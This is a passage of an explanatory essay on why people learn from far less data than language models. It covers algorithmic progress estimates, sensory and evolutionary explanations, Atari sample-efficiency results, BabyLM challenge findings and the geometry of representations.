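| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6 times | Yes |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16 to 60 times | Yes |
| Essay from Epoch AI | About 10 times | Yes |

The last three estimates also include at least some progress in training after pretraining. They are very uncertain, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used and few models are directly comparable. The essay's author gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. A critic he cites argues that one of his earlier estimates might be up to nine times too high, because it assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time.

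Text written by other models causes a further problem. A small model can learn quickly from a larger model's outputs, but researchers usually count only the small model's computation. The essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance and took 3% of the computation to train. This appears as a gain in efficiency, although much of the computation had already gone into training the larger model. The same problem applies to *s1*, because a stronger model wrote its thousand worked solutions.

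Progress may also have changed since the period that Patel and Han studied. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss that OpenAI published for its own models, measured on a fixed sample of its code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and that loss also fell. Larger models, better data and better architectures could all have contributed, but neither curve shows how much each contributed. Kaplan also notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

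The largest recent gains in reasoning may have come after pretraining, a stage that neither Patel and Han nor Gundlach and colleagues examined. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics questions as they would have from ten times the training computation. Data and models are harder to separate at this stage because, in reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions it learns from, so a better training method also produces better data.

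## Why do people need so much less data than language models?

People learn to reason from far less language than any leading model is trained on. If they can do this because their brains arrange what they learn better, that would be strong evidence that geometry matters more than the quantity of data. But people also have senses, larger networks and a long evolutionary history, and any of these could explain part of the difference.

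### How large is the gap?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

The leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million for people, and 200 trillion is a million times that figure. Patel's figure may be too high. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts children's input at 100,000 to 1 million words a month. Over 18 years, the higher rate adds up to about Patel's figure, and the lower rate to a tenth of it.

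The gap extends beyond language. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more training data, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience.

Patel argues that larger networks can't close the data gap between models and people. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while he puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. But he estimates that even unlimited parameters would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold, so it would still need 5,000 to 100,000 times as much as a person. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

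This is a good argument that size is not the whole explanation, if the scaling law holds for networks that large. Better training methods could still reduce the amount of data needed, and developers had little reason to look for them while new text was easy to get.

### What people know before they start

A teenager learning to drive already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do, whereas a language model starts from random parameters. On this view, the teenager's 20 hours of practice are a kind of fine-tuning, and comparing them with all of a network's training is unfair.

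*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey and colleagues, 2018) shows how much such knowledge helps. The researchers made several versions of a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers and takes a key to a door. Each version kept the same rules but removed something familiar. In one, plain blocks replaced the recognizable objects. In another, the empty space had the same texture as the platforms and ladders, so players couldn't see where they could walk. Other versions made similar things look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity no longer pulled downwards.

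Single changes slowed people down considerably. Hiding the main visual cues together raised the time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many fell back on memorizing which moves had worked.

The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on a smaller game of the same type. Hiding the meaning of the objects made little difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of what a key was for. But it learned more slowly when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. So both people and the agent benefited when similar objects behaved similarly, and people also benefited from prior knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge people had learned and how much they had inherited.

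Language models can also learn quickly once they have good representations. A model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool once and then use it correctly. Patel replies that pretrained models need enormous amounts of data to learn most new professional skills. Developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try it once or twice. Both points can be true if a model needs few examples for tasks close to what it already knows and many for other tasks.

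Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data is unfair, but he thinks a fair comparison would still favour the brain. He argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, car companies would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what they did.

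One possible obstacle is that the resulting network would be too large for a car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Byrnes doubts that this is the obstacle. Nobody has run the experiment, so the lack of such a car is only indirect evidence.

### Does sensory experience make up the difference?

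Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which a count of words ignores. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits of information per second. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so suppose that the second eye adds only 20%. A child who has been awake for 200 million seconds by the age of 12 has then received

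1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits.

A text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at roughly 4 bits per token. By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model.

Patel's far lower estimate puts all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, at least a hundred times less than the leading models receive. The two estimates differ because nobody knows how much of vision to count. A child who spends an hour in one room receives over 40 billion bits through the eyes, but learns little from most of them.

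Blind or deaf people provide better evidence than these estimates. Patel points out that they are as intelligent as anyone else, and that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes makes the same argument about people who are both deaf and blind. He believes over 99% of sensory data is visual, though he gives the figure from memory. If he is right, a blind child's senses supply at most about a seventh as much information as the text collection above.

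So the volume of sensory data is unlikely to explain human reasoning, but a smaller amount of the right experience could still matter. A blind child can pick things up, drop them and ask what they are, but a model that only reads text can't pick up or drop anything.

### What could evolution have supplied?

Patel doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, arguing that the genome is too small to store a pretrained network. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, though 3 billion letters at two bits each would take only about 0.75 gigabytes. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and loss functions for the brain, which then learns within a lifetime.

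This is a strong argument against inherited knowledge but a weaker one against an inherited geometry, because a useful inductive bias can be very short. For example, it takes one line to write the rule that when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Batzner and colleagues built this rule into a network that outperformed earlier models with up to 1,000 times less data. The genome has plenty of room for rules like that, but we don't know whether it contains any that save as much data in language or reasoning.

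### Learning Atari games in two hours

Video games allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can count exactly how much a system has played. The Atari 100k test allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. The system in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) learns to predict what will happen in a game and plans each move by predicting where several possible actions would lead. It also reviews its earlier play using its latest predictions, so it can learn from the same experience more than once.

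Its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, on a scale where a human player scores 1. Scores varied widely between games, as these approximate figures show.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

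The system beat the human player in 15 of the 26 games. It did best in games that require quick reactions and give frequent rewards, and worst in games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore or plan far ahead. People probably do better in those games because, as in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, they can guess what the objects are for.

The original EfficientZero shows how much data a better learning method can save. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports an average human-normalized score of 1.90 and a median of 1.16 after two hours of play. DQN, an older system, used 500 times as much play to reach an average of 2.20 and a median of 0.96. The saving is far larger than the scaling law for language models predicts from unlimited parameters. It may not carry over to language, because an Atari game has a few fixed rules that a network can learn quickly.

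Byrnes objects that the two hours leave out most of the training. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, learned from about 40 million games. He argues that this number would still matter if a later system played 100 real games and imagined the rest. People can also learn from imagined events, but they mostly stop attending to their surroundings while they imagine, so this takes time away from real experience. A computer can add millions of imagined games to the real ones. Byrnes finds it implausible that people unconsciously run much faster simulations.

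His objection matters for explaining human learning, but even if it is correct, an engineer with little data and plenty of computing power still benefits from needing less data.

### Children speed up as they learn

Frank compared children and language models on word learning. He used checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said, covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are

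odds = c × (t/18)^κ,

where t is the child's age in months and c depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, each month of experience counts the same. If κ is larger, later months count for more.

The fitted values of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months, a κ of 1 would raise that chance to 13% by 24 months, while a κ of 10.6 would raise it to 70%. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

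Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversations with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For the models, κ was about 1. Each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the remaining avoidable loss, no matter how much the model had already learned.

The contrast doesn't show why children speed up. Their brains mature over these years, so a two-year-old differs from a one-year-old in more than the number of words heard. The checklists also record what children say, which depends on their ability to pronounce words, while Frank scored the models on how well they predicted words. He suggests that children process speech faster as they grow and use the words they know to work out new ones. The second suggestion would fit a geometric explanation, in which a new word is easier to place because related words are already represented. But the models were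 also building up representations, and their learning didn't speed up.

### Training a model on one family's conversations

The language that children hear might be better training data than web text. Feng, Tan and Frank tested this in *Baby Scale* (2026) by training small models on transcripts from head-mounted cameras worn by young children in 20 English-speaking families. The table shows the results for one of them, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Guessing would score 50% on each test.

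| Training data | Tokens | Grammar | Properties of concepts | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| A sample from all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The models picked up some grammar but almost nothing about the world. Added variety helped in the experiments on compositional generalization, but mixing speech from 20 families did not help here when the total amount stayed the same, perhaps because the mixture contained no greater variety of words. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families could differ by several points, so quantity was not the only thing that mattered. Feng and colleagues tested 175 features of speech to find what made the difference, but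 they had only 25 training sets, so some of the patterns they found could be due to chance.

These models had much less to learn from than the children did, because the recordings captured only part of what each child heard and the models received the transcripts without the video. The experiment shows that small samples of children's speech are not unusually good training data for these models, but it can't show what a model would learn from everything a child experiences.

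### How close do models get with 100 million words?

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on either 10 million or 100 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that changing the architecture or training objective worked best, and that presenting easier text first was popular but less effective.

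Their baseline models allow an unusually direct comparison between improving the model and adding data. GPT-2 learns only to predict the next word. GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, also learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, and its architecture differs in several ways. The table shows both models' average scores on a set of language tests after ten passes over the data.

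| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 62.7 |

GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words did better on these tests than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so the better model more than made up for having a tenth of the data. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since the organizers describe GPT-2 as a naive baseline. They did not measure either model's representations.

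These models come closest to people on grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews results on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one. The best model in the review scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score about 90%. GPT-2 models trained on either 10 million or 50 million words barely did better than chance on forming questions, which has long been central to debates about how children learn grammar. Children master most grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

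Bazin and colleagues also found that models learn about as much grammar from Wikipedia as from speech to children. They expect realistic input to help a realistic model of a child, so they take this as a sign that children and models compute differently. The result is suggestive, but researchers disagree about how much speech to children matters even for children.

The fourth BabyLM challenge, in 2026, kept both word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score posted for the 100-million-word limit was 80.75% at the time of writing. One entry trained on 100 million words, described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), added attention heads that track relations between words. It beat the GPT-2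 baseline on eight of nine tests. Its world-knowledge score was the highest at the time of writing, but it was only 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

The same team's entry for 10 million words included a version that was also trained to predict its own next internal state. It scored 1.9 points higher on BLiMP and 2.7 points higher on world knowledge. This is weak evidence that shaping representations directly can help when data is scarce, though this version also had about 10% more parameters.

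Reasoning from new information in a prompt is harder still. The organizers of the 2025 challenge considered including examples in the test prompts, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from them. They cite earlier work in which the attention heads needed for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. If a token counts as a word, that is at least 12 times as many words as Patel estimates a person encounters by adulthood. People evidently acquire this ability in some other way, or from something other than text.

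### Is the difference geometric?

People might need less data than language models because they start with a better arrangement of representations, build one faster, or learn more from each example with a similar arrangement. Any of the three would produce the same gap in data, so we can't identify the cause from the gap alone.

Existing measurements of geometry do not settle which explanation is right. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues predicted errors in both artificial networks and the visual cortex of macaques, so the same geometric properties matter in brains and in networks. Russin and colleagues found that people and small Transformers make similar patterns of errors when they infer an order from neighbouring pairs. These similarities make it less likely that brains rely on a completely different kind of geometry, but they provide little evidence about how much data it takes to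 build one.

Of the child-scale studies, the one by Feng and colleagues comes closest to testing geometry. It measured how well the similarity between words in a model matches people's judgments. For the GPT-2 model in the table above, the correlation averaged 0.05 when the model was trained on one family's data and was 0.15 when it was trained on data from all 20 families. More data made the model's arrangement of words slightly more like a person's, but the two still had little in common. Researchers could learn more by tracking separation and effective dimension as a model's vocabulary grows, and checking whether models with a better arrangement need fewer examples to learn each new word.

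The game experiment by Dubey and colleagues is the best evidence that representations account for some of the gap, since changing only how a game looked made people take more than ten times as long to finish it. Those players had already spent years acquiring their representations, so the experiment shows that good representations reduce the data needed to learn a new task, but it doesn't explain how people acquire them from so little language.

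### Strong reasoning without human efficiency

A model can reason well even if it needs far more data than a person to learn. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules and goals for itself.

A language model is trained on more text than any person could read, but its developer only has to train it once. Patel points out that a company can then spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of uses.

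Sample efficiency matters more when there is little to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, which today's models learned about from millions of posts, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. If an AI invented a new technique tomorrow, there would be no such literature about it. The model could write its own examples, but this would take extra computation, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people.

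Forethought also distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go poorly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. Similarly, a geometry that suits one subject may be of little use in another, but a better way of learning geometries could reduce the data needed for both.
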